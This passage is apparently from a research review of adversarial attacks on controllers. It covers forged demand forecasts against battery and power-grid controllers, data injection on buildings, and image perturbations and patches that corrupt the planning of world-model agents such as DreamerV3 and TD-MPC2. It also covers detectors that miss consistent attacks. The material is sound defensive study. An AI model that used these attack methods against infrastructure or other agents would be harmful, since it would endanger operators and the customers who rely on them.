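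Li and colleagues conclude that attacks on cost and attacks on constraints are independent. The battery's equations support this for the attack on the largest action. If the peak falls in the middle of the 120 hours, that attack adds only about 4% as much cost as the worst forgery. The equations don't support it for the attack on total effort. When demand is always positive, that attack is close to an equal shift in every hour, which adds nearly as much cost as the worst forgery.

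The gradient method fails when the gradient is zero, as it is for the control cost at the true forecast. The plan already minimises the cost there, so a tiny forgery in any direction has no first-order effect, and the formula returns the true forecast unchanged. Li and colleagues note that second derivatives would solve this but are hard to compute for a constrained optimiser. In the battery example, the attacker could avoid the problem by starting from a small random error. Each gradient step then multiplies the error by Ψ, and after a few steps the worst pattern dominates.

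An optimiser never plans an action above the permitted maximum, whatever the forecast. But it uses the forged demand to check whether the battery's future charge will stay within its limits, so the real charge can break a limit that the plan satisfies. A forgery can also leave the optimiser with no plan that satisfies every limit, a possibility that Li and colleagues mention but don't demonstrate in their experiments.

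In a small example from *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Integrated Electricity-Gas Systems* (2023), an attacker falsifies the loads at two points in a power network as 2.5 and 7.5 MW. No schedule can satisfy these false loads without running one generator below its minimum output, so the operator has to shut that generator down, at a total cost of $2,110. The worst attack found by the usual method costs less, because that method searches only among attacks that leave the operator's problem solvable and can therefore miss more harmful ones.

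*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages according to forecasts of their demand. The attacker alters a few entries in the weather data that feed the forecast, choosing those with the largest gradients. Without access to the forecasting model, the attacker can estimate each gradient from two queries, with the entry slightly raised in one and slightly lowered in the other. On a simulated 123-bus network, the forged forecasts made some stages of the plan infeasible under the real demand. Generators could not match the load or could not change their output fast enough, so critical customers might have stayed without power.

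### Getting a false forecast to the controller

Li and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the controller's equations and cost function and can write any numbers into the forecast. They also assume that the controller has exact information about its own state but follows a fixed plan, so feedback never corrects the drift. In practice, an attacker may be unable to edit the forecast and may have to mislead the model that produces it.

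Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, had already studied an attacker who steers a model's forecasts by changing the real world. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent values. The attacker changes the actual series so that the model's predictions approach a chosen target. For example, someone might switch on machines today to raise tomorrow's demand forecast. The attacker minimizes the squared distance of the predictions from the target plus a penalty on the squared size of the changes. For a linear series, this is an LQR problem with the attacker as the controller. For a nonlinear series, Chen and Zhu used MPC.

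In one linear test, the attacker's average cost was 133.9 without an attack and 11.5 with the LQR attack. A greedy attacker, who considered only the next prediction, had a cost of 1,492 because its changes made later predictions worse and worse. Looking ahead mattered much less on a nonlinear model of US economic growth, where MPC cut the cost by 56% and the greedy method by 53%. Chen and Zhu also tested an attacker who knew neither the series' dynamics nor the forecasting model. This attacker watched for 17 steps and fitted linear models to both before attacking. Its cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge, but it still brought the forecasts close to the target within about ten steps.

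Most later attackers falsify the forecaster's inputs instead. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) altered the temperatures used to predict electricity demand. Forecasts that were too high made the operator start extra generators. Small temperature changes added little to the cost, but larger ones sometimes led to a completely different schedule. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. In a ten-week test, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days under one attack method and 31% under another. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) extended the work to whole networks, where the attacker could aim either to raise costs or to force the operator to cut off customers.

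The harm can also vary through the day. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated attacks on a model of the Texas grid. The attacks raised the overall cost of generation but lowered it in some hours. The most vulnerable hours were between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand and prices were high. The study then used a battery to absorb the attacks' effects.

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) examined large models trained to forecast many kinds of series and found that the most recent readings tended to be the most vulnerable. An attack that alters only the latest data may therefore be nearly as effective as one that alters all the input. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out a flaw in many published attacks. A forecaster that updates every hour uses the same reading in several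 overlapping windows, and these attacks may change that reading by a different amount in each window. An attacker couldn't do this by altering the stored data, where each reading has only one value.

### When a larger forecast error does less harm

Most attacks on forecasters try to make the forecast as wrong as possible, which may not do the most harm to the controller. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) tests this on factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicts the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. An optimiser then schedules production. The attacker knows the network and can alter its inputs.

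One attack pushed the predicted prices as far from the original prediction as it could. The other, the mirror attack, tried to invert the day's price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factories much more money.

The scheduling problem explains why. Suppose a factory must make two units of product in two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 units in each, and electricity costs €40 per unit of product in the first hour and €60 in the second. The best plan is to make 1.5 units in the first hour, for a total cost of €90. A forged forecast of €140 and €160 doesn't change the plan, even though each price is off by €100. A forecast of €51 and €49 is off by only €11 in each hour, but it reverses the plan, and the factory pays €110.

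Adding the same amount to every hour of the forecast is close to the worst attack on the battery, but it does nothing to a factory with a fixed daily output. The factory's scheduling problem is a linear programme, so its best plan stays the same until prices change enough to make another plan cheaper. Below that point the gradient of the plan is zero, so Li and colleagues' gradient method would have no direction in which to change the forecast.

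Kortmann and Cramer judged that changes of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in the network's inputs would be easy to notice. Under attacks within that limit, the factories kept about 90% of what they saved by shifting production. At five times the limit, the mirror attack wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories. When the forecast is good, more flexible factories save more (8.3% with 50% spare capacity, 3.2% with 5%), but a false forecast can also move more of their production into the wrong hours.

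These results come from one month of prices. The mirror attack is a rule of thumb, so a better attack might do more damage within the same limit. Kortmann and Cramer recommend building the optimiser's sensitivities into the attack. For a linear controller, Li and colleagues' matrix Ψ already contains them. If a small change d in the forecaster's inputs changes the forecast by Jd, the added cost is dᵀJᵀΨJd, and the worst change of a given size lies along the eigenvector of JᵀΨJ with the largest eigenvalue.

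### Deciding how far to trust a forecast

A controller that ignored every forecast would be immune to forgery, but it would lose the benefit of true forecasts. A different group, Li, Yang and colleagues, proposed an adjustable compromise in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021). They multiply every forecast term in the LQR controller's formula by λ, a level of trust between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the controller uses the forecast in full, and at λ = 0 it reacts only to the measured state. The table gives the battery's hourly cost when the true demand is one unit every hour and the forecast is also constant.

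| Forecast | Full trust (λ = 1) | Half trust (λ = 0.5) | No trust (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 213 | 42.9 | 3.6 |

Li, Yang and colleagues measure performance by the competitive ratio, the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. With full trust in the forecast, the ratio is 1 when the forecast is correct but has no upper limit when it is false. With no trust, the ratio always stays below a constant. At any fixed level of trust above zero, the cost has no upper limit if the attacker can make the forecast as large as they like.

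The best λ depends on how accurate the forecasts are, which isn't known in advance. At each step, the self-tuning version therefore picks the λ that would have worked best on the forecasts so far. If the forecast always shows 4 when the true demand is 1, the controller settles on λ = 0.25, and the hourly cost falls back to 1.0. Steady exaggeration is one of the most harmful forgeries against a fixed plan, but it is among the easiest to correct when the controller can compare forecasts with what happened.

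An attacker who changes tactics is harder to defend against. The guarantee for the self-tuning controller contains a term that grows with variation in the demand and the forecasts, and the researchers concede that the guarantee is loose when this variation is high. An attacker could leave the forecasts alone until the controller relies on them, then forge one with a large error.

One of their tests closely resembles Li and colleagues' battery. A charging station serves electric cars from batteries that it tries to keep near a target level. The self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen with hindsight, both with artificial arrivals and with one day of real charging records. The researchers reported the worst of several runs, but the forecast errors were random and so probably much milder than a forgery computed from Ψ.

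*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), by the study's first author, extends the method to nonlinear systems with constraints. At every step, the controller receives a new forecast of the next k steps. It can't score a forecast until those k steps have passed, so it adjusts λ with a delay of k steps. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the guarantee no longer depends on the variation term. The paper also states a lower bound on the competitive ratio that matches the guarantee up to a constant factor. The theorem is stated for every controller, but the proof covers only controllers that weight the forecast by some λ.

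In one test, a simulated robot had to follow a moving target for 200 steps. Its forecasts were perfect except during the middle third, when large random errors corrupted two of every five. Ordinary MPC became unstable. The new controller reduced its trust almost to zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers. Because of the five-step delay, it still applied the old level of trust to the first few forged forecasts. The method also relies on learning the true values afterwards, so an attacker who forged both the forecast and the later measurement of demand could keep the controller's trust high.

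## How forging an input differs from changing the dynamics

Li and colleagues contrast their forged forecast with five earlier attacks, which they describe as changing the dynamics of a reinforcement learning agent. Only the attacks of Pinto and colleagues and of Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer clearly fit that description. Of the other three, Gleave and colleagues' opponent harms the runner mostly through what the runner sees, Zhang and Zhu's attacker alters training data, and Zhang, Hu and Başar's adversary attacks a linear controller much like the battery's.

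The contrast therefore doesn't sort the attacks by what they alter. It doesn't sort them by method either, since Zhang, Hu and Başar also calculate with the system's equations. Isolating the effect of forging an input requires comparing attacks that alter different things but have the same victim and the same attacker knowledge.

### Known cases of each combination

The contrast leaves out attacks like the one in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (Ghai, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), where the attacker knows the equations of the physical system and uses them to compute harmful real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but treats the controller as a black box. The controllers they tested included an LQR controller. Marquis and colleagues trained an adversary by trial and error to alter the aerodynamics of an aircraft whose controller was designed by engineers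 from the aircraft's equations.

Attackers can also forge inputs without knowing the victim's internals. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) considers a power grid operator who keeps a learned controller secret. The attacker sees the controller's observations, treats the controller as an unknown smooth function, and alters the observations slightly enough to pass the check for bad data. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* mainly attacks learned walking controllers, but it also trains an attacker against an MPC controller for a four-legged robot. The attacker makes the simulated robot fall by falsifying the orientation readings and the operator's commands.

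| What the attacker alters | Source of the attack | Learned policy | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | Known equations or weights | Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack on motor commands | Ghai and colleagues' disturbances |
| What really happens | Practice against the victim | Gleave and colleagues' opponents | Marquis and colleagues' changes to the aerodynamics |
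| An input | Known equations or weights | Huang and colleagues' altered game frames | Li and colleagues' forged forecasts |
| An input | Practice or observation | False grid data in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* | False readings and commands in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* |

Some victims fit neither of the last two columns. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) studies a method that computes a heating controller directly from recordings, without a neural network or an explicit model of the building. On a digital replica of a test building in Stockholm, subtle changes to the recordings made the controller significantly worse.

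### The same battery attacked in both ways

Suppose the battery starts at its target and the true demand is zero for 120 hours. With a budget of δ = 1 for the whole period, the attacker can either impose real, unforeseen demand w on the battery, or leave the battery alone and add an error e to the forecast.

Take the fixed plan first. When real demand arrives unforeseen, the plan is to do nothing, so every unit stays in the battery until the end. The cost is the sum of the squared running totals:

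Σₜ [ w(0) + w(1) + … + w(t) ]²

Its largest possible value is g = 1/(4 sin²(π/482)), or about 5,885. The worst forged forecast leads to a cost of g²/(1 + g), or about 5,884, as in the derivation of the forecast attack. The two values are close because the controller plans to cancel 99.98% of the false demand. Since that demand never arrives, the planned actions move the battery almost as far as real demand would have, but in the opposite direction.

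With feedback, the controller measures the battery every hour and uses the long-horizon LQR rule. The most harmful real disturbance is then a steady one. One unit every hour holds the battery 1.618 units off target, at the hourly cost of 3.62 found earlier. If the forecast instead shows one unit every hour and none arrives, the forecast terms in the rule add up to 1, so u = 0.618x + 1. The battery settles at x = −1.618, where the correction for the low battery cancels the preparation for false demand, so u = 0 and the hourly cost is 2.618.

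Steady demand is the worst case for both attacks because the rule damps rapid variation. A forecast error that changes sign every hour adds a cost of only 0.52 per unit of squared error. The table gives the worst case for each attack and for altered actions, where the equipment delivers something other than what the controller chose.

| What the attacker changes | Cost with a fixed plan | Cost with feedback |
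|---|---|---|
| Real demand, unforeseen | 5,885 | 3.62 |
| Executed actions | 5,886 | 2.62 |
| Demand forecast | 5,884 | 2.62 |

Feedback reduces the damage from real demand by a factor of about 1,600 and the damage from a forged forecast by a factor of about 2,200. Switching attacks changes the cost by less than 0.1% with a fixed plan and by at most 38% with feedback. The large damage in Li and colleagues' experiments therefore comes from the lack of feedback, and an unforeseen real disturbance would have done as much harm.

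On the paper's real electricity data, a budget of 20 raised the cost by 8,500%. With feedback, the worst forgery of the same size would add 2.618 × 20², or about 1,050, to the normal cost of about 27,700, a rise of roughly 4%. The damage would also stop growing with the square of the planning period, because the battery would no longer accumulate the error.

This calculation assumes that the false forecast for each hour stays the same as that hour approaches. A controller that replans every hour may receive a new forecast each time, and an attacker might have a fresh budget δ for each one. The attacker could then add as much as 1.17δ² every hour, or about 140δ² over the whole period. That is 54 times as much as with a single budget, but still far below 5,884δ².

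Many real schedules fall between a fixed plan and hourly feedback. If an operator follows each day's plan for 24 hours, the worst forgery can add about 242δ² within the day. Feedback also can't recover money already spent, as when the factories bought electricity at the wrong hours.

### A forged forecast as an altered action

A forged forecast affects the battery only by changing the controller's action. The battery behaves exactly as it would if the controller had the correct forecast but someone had tampered with its commands.

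*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes such tampering formally, with an adversary that sees the state and changes each component of the action by at most ε. For the battery with feedback, a forecast error e is equivalent to the action perturbation

d(t) = 0.618 [ e(t) + 0.382 e(t+1) + 0.146 e(t+2) + … ]

Each unit of squared action perturbation adds 2.618 to the cost, whatever its pattern. A steady forecast error of one unit perturbs the action by one unit, so it does as much harm as perturbing the action directly by that amount. If the forecast error changes sign every hour, the rule reduces the resulting action perturbation to 0.447 units. Against this controller, forging the forecast can do at most as much damage as an attack of the same size on the actions.

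The same reasoning applies to false observations, which also affect the outcome only through the victim's choices. Their harm depends on how strongly the policy responds to them. A change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to make a Pong agent move its paddle the wrong way, whereas the battery's rule never amplifies a forecast error.

Even with a forged forecast, the optimiser never sets a charge above the permitted maximum, while someone who controls the charger might deliver more. However, the equipment still carries out the controller's command correctly, so comparing commands with actions will not expose the forgery. The operator has to compare the forecast with the demand that follows.

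### Small changes and the current state

The two attacks differ more when the battery is away from its target. Suppose it is one unit too full and the controller uses feedback. The remaining cost without an attack is 1.618. If the attacker pushes the battery by w, this becomes

1.618 (1 + w)² = 1.618 + 3.236w + 1.618w²

Because of the middle term, even a small push can raise the cost substantially. A push of −0.1, however, lowers the cost by 0.31 because it helps to empty the battery, so the attacker has to know whether the battery is above or below its target.

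The correct plan already minimises the cost, so a forecast error has no such middle term, and the worst forgery is the same whatever the state of the battery. Raising or lowering the forecast for one hour by 0.1 increases the cost by about 0.012. The lack of a middle term also limits the harm from small errors. If the attacker's budget shrinks tenfold, the damage from a forged forecast falls a hundredfold, but the damage from a well-timed push falls only about tenfold.

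A limit on the battery's charge can remove this protection. Suppose the controller plans one hour ahead from x = 1 and must end at or below x = 0.2. With no demand, the best permitted action is u = 0.8, at a cost of 0.68. If the forecast falsely shows 0.1 units of demand, the controller chooses u = 0.9 to stay within the limit, and the cost rises by 0.14. Without the limit, the same forgery would add only 0.005. If the false demand is −0.1, the controller chooses u = 0.7 and the cost falls by 0.10, but the battery ends at 0.3, which breaks the limit. The direction of the forgery matters here, and an attacker needs to know whether the battery is near its limit.

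Ghai and colleagues' attack has to deal with the state-dependent term that a forged forecast normally lacks. Their attacker makes each disturbance a linear function of the controller's recent actions. If z stands for the coefficients of this function, the attacker solves a problem of the form

maximise over z: zᵀPz + pᵀz, subject to ‖z‖ ≤ D

The matrix P plays the same kind of role as Ψ in the forecast attack. The vector p appears because the controller's actions are already moving the system, so a small disturbance can raise or lower the cost to first order. The problem isn't convex, but algorithms can find its global solution efficiently. After each step, the attacker observes the controller's latest action, updates P and p, adds a little randomness, and solves the problem again.

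Ghai and colleagues prove that the attacker's total shortfall against the best fixed choice of z grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero. This comparison holds the controller's recorded actions fixed, even though a feedback controller would have acted differently under a different disturbance.

The attack was tested for 200 steps on each of 11 randomly generated linear systems with four state variables. The table gives the damage relative to the strongest attack on each controller. The adaptive controller adjusts its rule as it observes disturbances.

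| Disturbance | LQR | Adaptive controller | H-infinity controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghai and colleagues' method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H-infinity opponent | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Random directions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The H-infinity opponent computes its disturbances from the equations alone and does not adapt to the actual controller, yet it did nearly as much damage as the new method. Adaptation mattered more in tests on a simulated drone, where both methods used wind to attack the widely used PX4 autopilot. The autopilot weakened the effect of the H-infinity opponent, but the new method adjusted and remained effective. The new method used a linear approximation of the drone fitted to simulator data, so it doesn't require exact equations.

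### Whether known equations help the attacker or the defender

An attacker who knows the equations can calculate the worst forgery without practising on the victim. The advantage over simpler forgeries depends on the controller. A random forgery does only about 1% of the maximum damage to the battery's fixed plan, but 45% with feedback. Exaggerating every hour equally does 83% of the maximum damage to the fixed plan and almost all of it with feedback. Knowing the equations probably helps more in a system with many state variables, where no such simple forgery is obvious. In Ghai and colleagues' systems, random disturbances did only a third of the maximum damage to LQR.

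Replacing the controller with a trained policy would not hide this information. An agent that learned the battery task perfectly would follow the same rule as LQR, so an attacker who knew the battery's equations could attack it without seeing its weights. An attacker who didn't know the equations could fit an approximate model to recordings, as Weng and colleagues did. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues that the optimal controller for a task with partial, noisy measurements can be fragile, and that an agent that learns the task without a model can be fragile in the same way. The paper proposes adding random perturbations to the agent's actions during training as a remedy.

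A defender can use the equations to calculate the worst case before the controller goes into use. A result of 5,884 for the fixed plan and 2.62 for feedback would give an engineer a strong reason to add feedback. The equations also lead to the H-infinity rule u = x, which ignores forecasts and limits the cost of any real disturbance to 2.0 per unit of squared size. Ignoring forecasts raises the cost when they are accurate, but the engineer can calculate that increase too.

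Equations can also protect a learned policy. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines a neural controller for a small power grid with a simpler backup controller. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that proves the backup controller will keep the system out of unsafe states. If the neural controller is about to move the system outside the region this proof covers, the backup takes over.

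The researchers searched 100,000 starting states in each of three versions of the grid for small input changes that would make the neural controller unsafe. They found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. In all 19, the neural controller violated the safety limits, while the combined system stayed safe and later returned control to the neural network. There were few cases, and the attack targeted the neural controller, not the switch. If an attacker could also forge the state that the switch uses, an unsafe action might satisfy the certificate.

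Such guarantees cover only the disturbances the designer has modelled. Schott and colleagues note that these safety methods suit well-controlled environments, where engineers can measure the uncertainties and write down the constraints. There, known equations seem to help the defender more than the attacker. The attacker can use them to find the worst case, but the defender can change the controller so that the worst case does less harm.

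### Learned policies and model-based controllers under the same disturbances

No published experiment appears to have exposed a learned policy and an MPC controller to the same forged forecasts. In the closest comparison with an adversary, Marquis and colleagues tested a learned aircraft controller and a model-based one, which was designed from the aircraft's equations but was not MPC. The learned controller had trained against an adversary for 1,000 rounds, twice as long as the best agents in their earlier comparison. Each figure is the mean distance from the path over 1,000 simulated flights.

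| Controller | Random aerodynamic errors | Adversarial errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 21% |
| Model-based | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 20% |

The learned controller stayed much closer to the path, but the adversary increased each controller's error by about a fifth. The learned controller flew better under all the tested conditions, but this isn't evidence that it is especially resistant to attack.

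Experiments with random disturbances give conflicting results on which kind of controller is more robust, even for the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019) hit the cart with sudden forces whose direction depended on its position. Their learning method, which trains against a disturber, kept the pole up more often than MPC and LQR. When they changed the pole's length and the cart's mass, all the learned controllers were more robust than LQR over most of the range tested.

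*safe-control-gym* (2021) reports that changes in the pole's length affected LQR and a version of MPC with a partly learned model less than they affected policies trained without a model. Neither model-based controller handled noise added to its actions better than the learned policies did, and the MPC controller may have done worse because it acted less often. A policy trained against adversarial input disturbances handled input noise well but was less robust to changes in the pole.

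*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) also shows that robustness depends on what the disturbance alters. In its cart-pole tests, an ordinary PPO agent kept almost all of its reward under a constant disturbance of up to 5 newtons to its actions. Noise in the external dynamics lowered reward by similar amounts for all four agents tested, including two trained against adversaries. Good performance against one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

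The results are also mixed for more complicated machines:

- **Aircraft fuel tanks.** Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020), in *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, found that learned controllers coped better than MPC with lasting faults and noisy sensors.
- **A drone that changes shape as it lands.** In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), the learned policy recovered very well from pushes up to a certain force. MPC performed more evenly across the range of forces and often reached its goal, but it also often hit the ground too hard.
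- **A four-legged robot.** Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, applied sudden velocity changes of 0.5 to 5 metres per second in six directions. A controller based on MPC stayed up in 50.35% of trials, compared with 77.29% for a hybrid in which a learned policy replaced the MPC layer.

The hybrid robot still used model-based equations to turn the policy's commands into joint movements, so its success cannot be credited to learning alone. The policy had also trained on pushes of up to 3 metres per second.

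Surviving random pushes is little evidence that a controller can withstand an attack. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, four standard push tests failed to topple a robot running a learned walking controller in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary with the same maximum force of 100 newtons toppled it every time. The study's attack on MPC used the same limits on false readings and commands as its attack on a state-of-the-art learned controller, but the two controllers ran on different robots, and the study gives no failure rate for MPC. According to the paper, a fair comparison would first have to establish that each controller is as good as its method allows.

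In *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023) computed separate attacks for two controllers of the same building, neither of which was a learned policy. One used MPC, and the other was a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which reacts to the present and accumulated temperature error without a model. The attacker could falsify one room's temperature reading by up to 5 degrees and tried to make the heat pump work harder.

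| Measure | MPC, normal | MPC, attacked | PI, normal | PI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared temperature error, south room | 1.68 | 4.28 | 5.06 | 6.09 |
| Estimated life of heat pump | 15 years | 13.2 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Valve operations, central room | 16 | 15 | 33 | 980 |

Under attack, MPC still held the temperature more accurately than the PI controller, but it lost much of its advantage and wore out the heat pump. The PI controller wore out a valve instead. Which controller is more vulnerable therefore depends on whether the operator cares most about comfort, the heat pump or the valves.

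## Attacks on agents that plan with a learned model

Some reinforcement learning agents use a world model to predict the results of their actions, as model-based controllers do, but they learn the model from experience instead of relying on an engineer to write its equations. In 2026, several research groups tested how these agents fail when someone alters the images they receive.

### Planning before acting and planning while acting

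An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network, the learned dynamics, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Other networks predict the immediate reward R and the total later reward Q.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent that plans every time it acts. It samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead over H steps, and gives each the score

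γᴴ Q(z(H), a(H)) + Σₕ γʰ R(z(h), a(h)), for h from 0 to H − 1

The agent then samples more sequences like the best ones, repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. This is model predictive control with trained networks instead of equations.

Dreamer agents plan in advance. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), imagines 15-step trajectories and uses them to train an actor and a critic. When DreamerV3 acts, the actor chooses an action directly from the latent state, without comparing plans. *Reinforcement Learning* calls planning in advance "background planning" and notes that PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, used MPC.

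### From an altered image to a different plan

Suppose an agent reads a battery's charge from a picture of a gauge and compares three plans for the next hour. If the battery is x units above its target and a plan discharges u units, the agent predicts a penalty of u² + (x − u)², the wear plus the squared distance from the target afterwards. The battery is actually 0.4 units above its target, but an altered picture makes the encoder return 0.6.

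| Plan | Predicted cost from x = 0.4 | Predicted cost from x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| u = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| u = 1 | 1.36 | 1.16 |

The agent now discharges 0.5 units instead of doing nothing, and the real cost rises from 0.16 to 0.26. Its model correctly predicts what each plan would do from x = 0.6, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the mistake. The attacker only needs to make one worse plan rank above the best one, and raising all three predicted costs equally would not do that. The ranking changes when the reading passes 0.5, so an error of 0.05 has no effect here, although it would slightly change the action of an LQR controller.

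In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) traced how such an error affects planning with LeWorldModel, a world model. The planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to that of the goal. In the main task, Push-T, the planner must push a T-shaped block into a given position.

The attacker changed each pixel of the goal image by at most 4/255 to make the encoder's output resemble that for a scene with the block about 17 pixels away. In 73% of test scenes, a separate network that read positions from the latent state placed the block closer to the false position than to the true one. The success rate fell from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice the size had no effect. A genuine picture of the wrong goal reduced the success rate to 18%, so the perturbation lowered it about 80%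 as much.

Feedback doesn't correct this error. The planner keeps replanning from the block's real position, but every plan leads to the wrong place, just as a battery controller with a false target keeps returning the battery to that target. When the attack altered the live camera images instead, success fell to 35%.

LeWorldModel has a built-in "surprise" measure, which compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces next. With its threshold set to flag 5% of normal clips, the measure detected every isolated false frame and 57% of the attacks that altered all the frames consistently. It can't detect a false goal, because the model never predicts the goal image.

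Misleading the encoder does not always make the task fail. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a perturbation of 8/255 moved the encoded goal almost all the way to the false one, but the success rate fell only from 70% to 53%. In 73% of those episodes, the cube started close enough to its real goal. The attacks require the encoder's weights and a way to produce images of false scenes, and Bhosikar and colleagues tested them only on digital images.

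### Why accurate predictions do not protect the ranking

A planner can choose a bad plan even without an attack. Training reduces a world model's average error on recorded experience, but the planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and that plan may look good only because the model's prediction is wrong.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a planner that tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. If the errors in predicted cost were independent and followed a normal distribution, the lowest of the 9,000 errors would be nearly four standard deviations below zero. A bad plan whose cost is underestimated by that much can easily rank above a good plan whose cost is predicted accurately.

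One task, Wall, requires moving through a door between two rooms. With the world model DINO-WM, the planner's success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, 85% of the average difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real, but by round 20 only 44% was.

The model was trained on incorrect position records and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, though its error on validation data was normal. As a result, the planner chose actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The problem varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

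Their remedy uses a small network to infer, from the predicted states, which actions could have produced them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Shorter searches with replanning reached 88% without the check, and adding it raised success by only one percentage point. Where the planner was already reliable, the check gave no significant benefit, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. The check would probably not detect a forged image like the one in the battery example, because the plan's actions in that example match the predicted states.

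### Attacking the ranking on purpose

*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, May 2026) presents an attack designed to change the ranking of an agent's imagined trajectories. The attacker adds a small, fixed patch to the agent's images while it runs. The patch lowers the scores that the world model gives to the most promising parts of these trajectories. To design the patch, the attacker needs recordings of a few episodes and full knowledge of the agent's networks. The paper calls this a backdoor attack, although the attacker plants nothing during training.

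The baseline was a random patch. The table lists the average drop in the agent's score on each non-Atari task and on one of the four Atari games.

| Agent | Task | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Crafter (survival game) | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah Run | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Dog Run | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Humanoid Walk | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker Walk | −0.2% | 18.5% |
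| DreamerV3 | Seaquest (Atari) | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper Hop | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah Run | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker Walk | 1.9% | 92.4% |

The paper also reports success rates close to 100%, but it counts an episode as a success if the score falls at all, so a patch with no effect would succeed about half the time. The Atari results are of little use for ranking the attacks, because a random patch ruined the agent's play in all four games.

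On the two tasks that both agents performed, TD-MPC2 lost more than 90% of its score and DreamerV3 lost about 20%. Ranking may explain the difference, since only TD-MPC2 compares plans while it acts. But the agents differ in other ways too, and two tasks are not enough to establish the cause. Duan and colleagues describe both agents as relying on rankings, but the patch must harm DreamerV3 by corrupting the latent state that its actor reads.

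The patch reordered the imagined trajectories rather than just lowering all their scores. The gap between the normal and patched latent states grew in the first few imagined steps and then stayed large, so the dynamics did not correct the error. In a test at half the usual attack strength, the full method reduced scores by 41%. It reduced them by 31% without two terms that stabilise the optimisation, and barely worked without the focus on high scores. That focus applies to the best steps within each trajectory and involves no comparison between trajectories, so the reordering is an indirect result.

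None of the four image defences tested stopped the attack. Blurring reduced the damage most, median filtering and JPEG compression helped moderately, and reducing the number of colours hardly helped.

### Searching for the strongest attack

A weak attack can make an agent look robust. Researchers have to choose the attack algorithm, the largest change per pixel and the number of optimisation steps, and testing each combination means running the agent for whole episodes. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, also published in May 2026, automated this choice in two stages:

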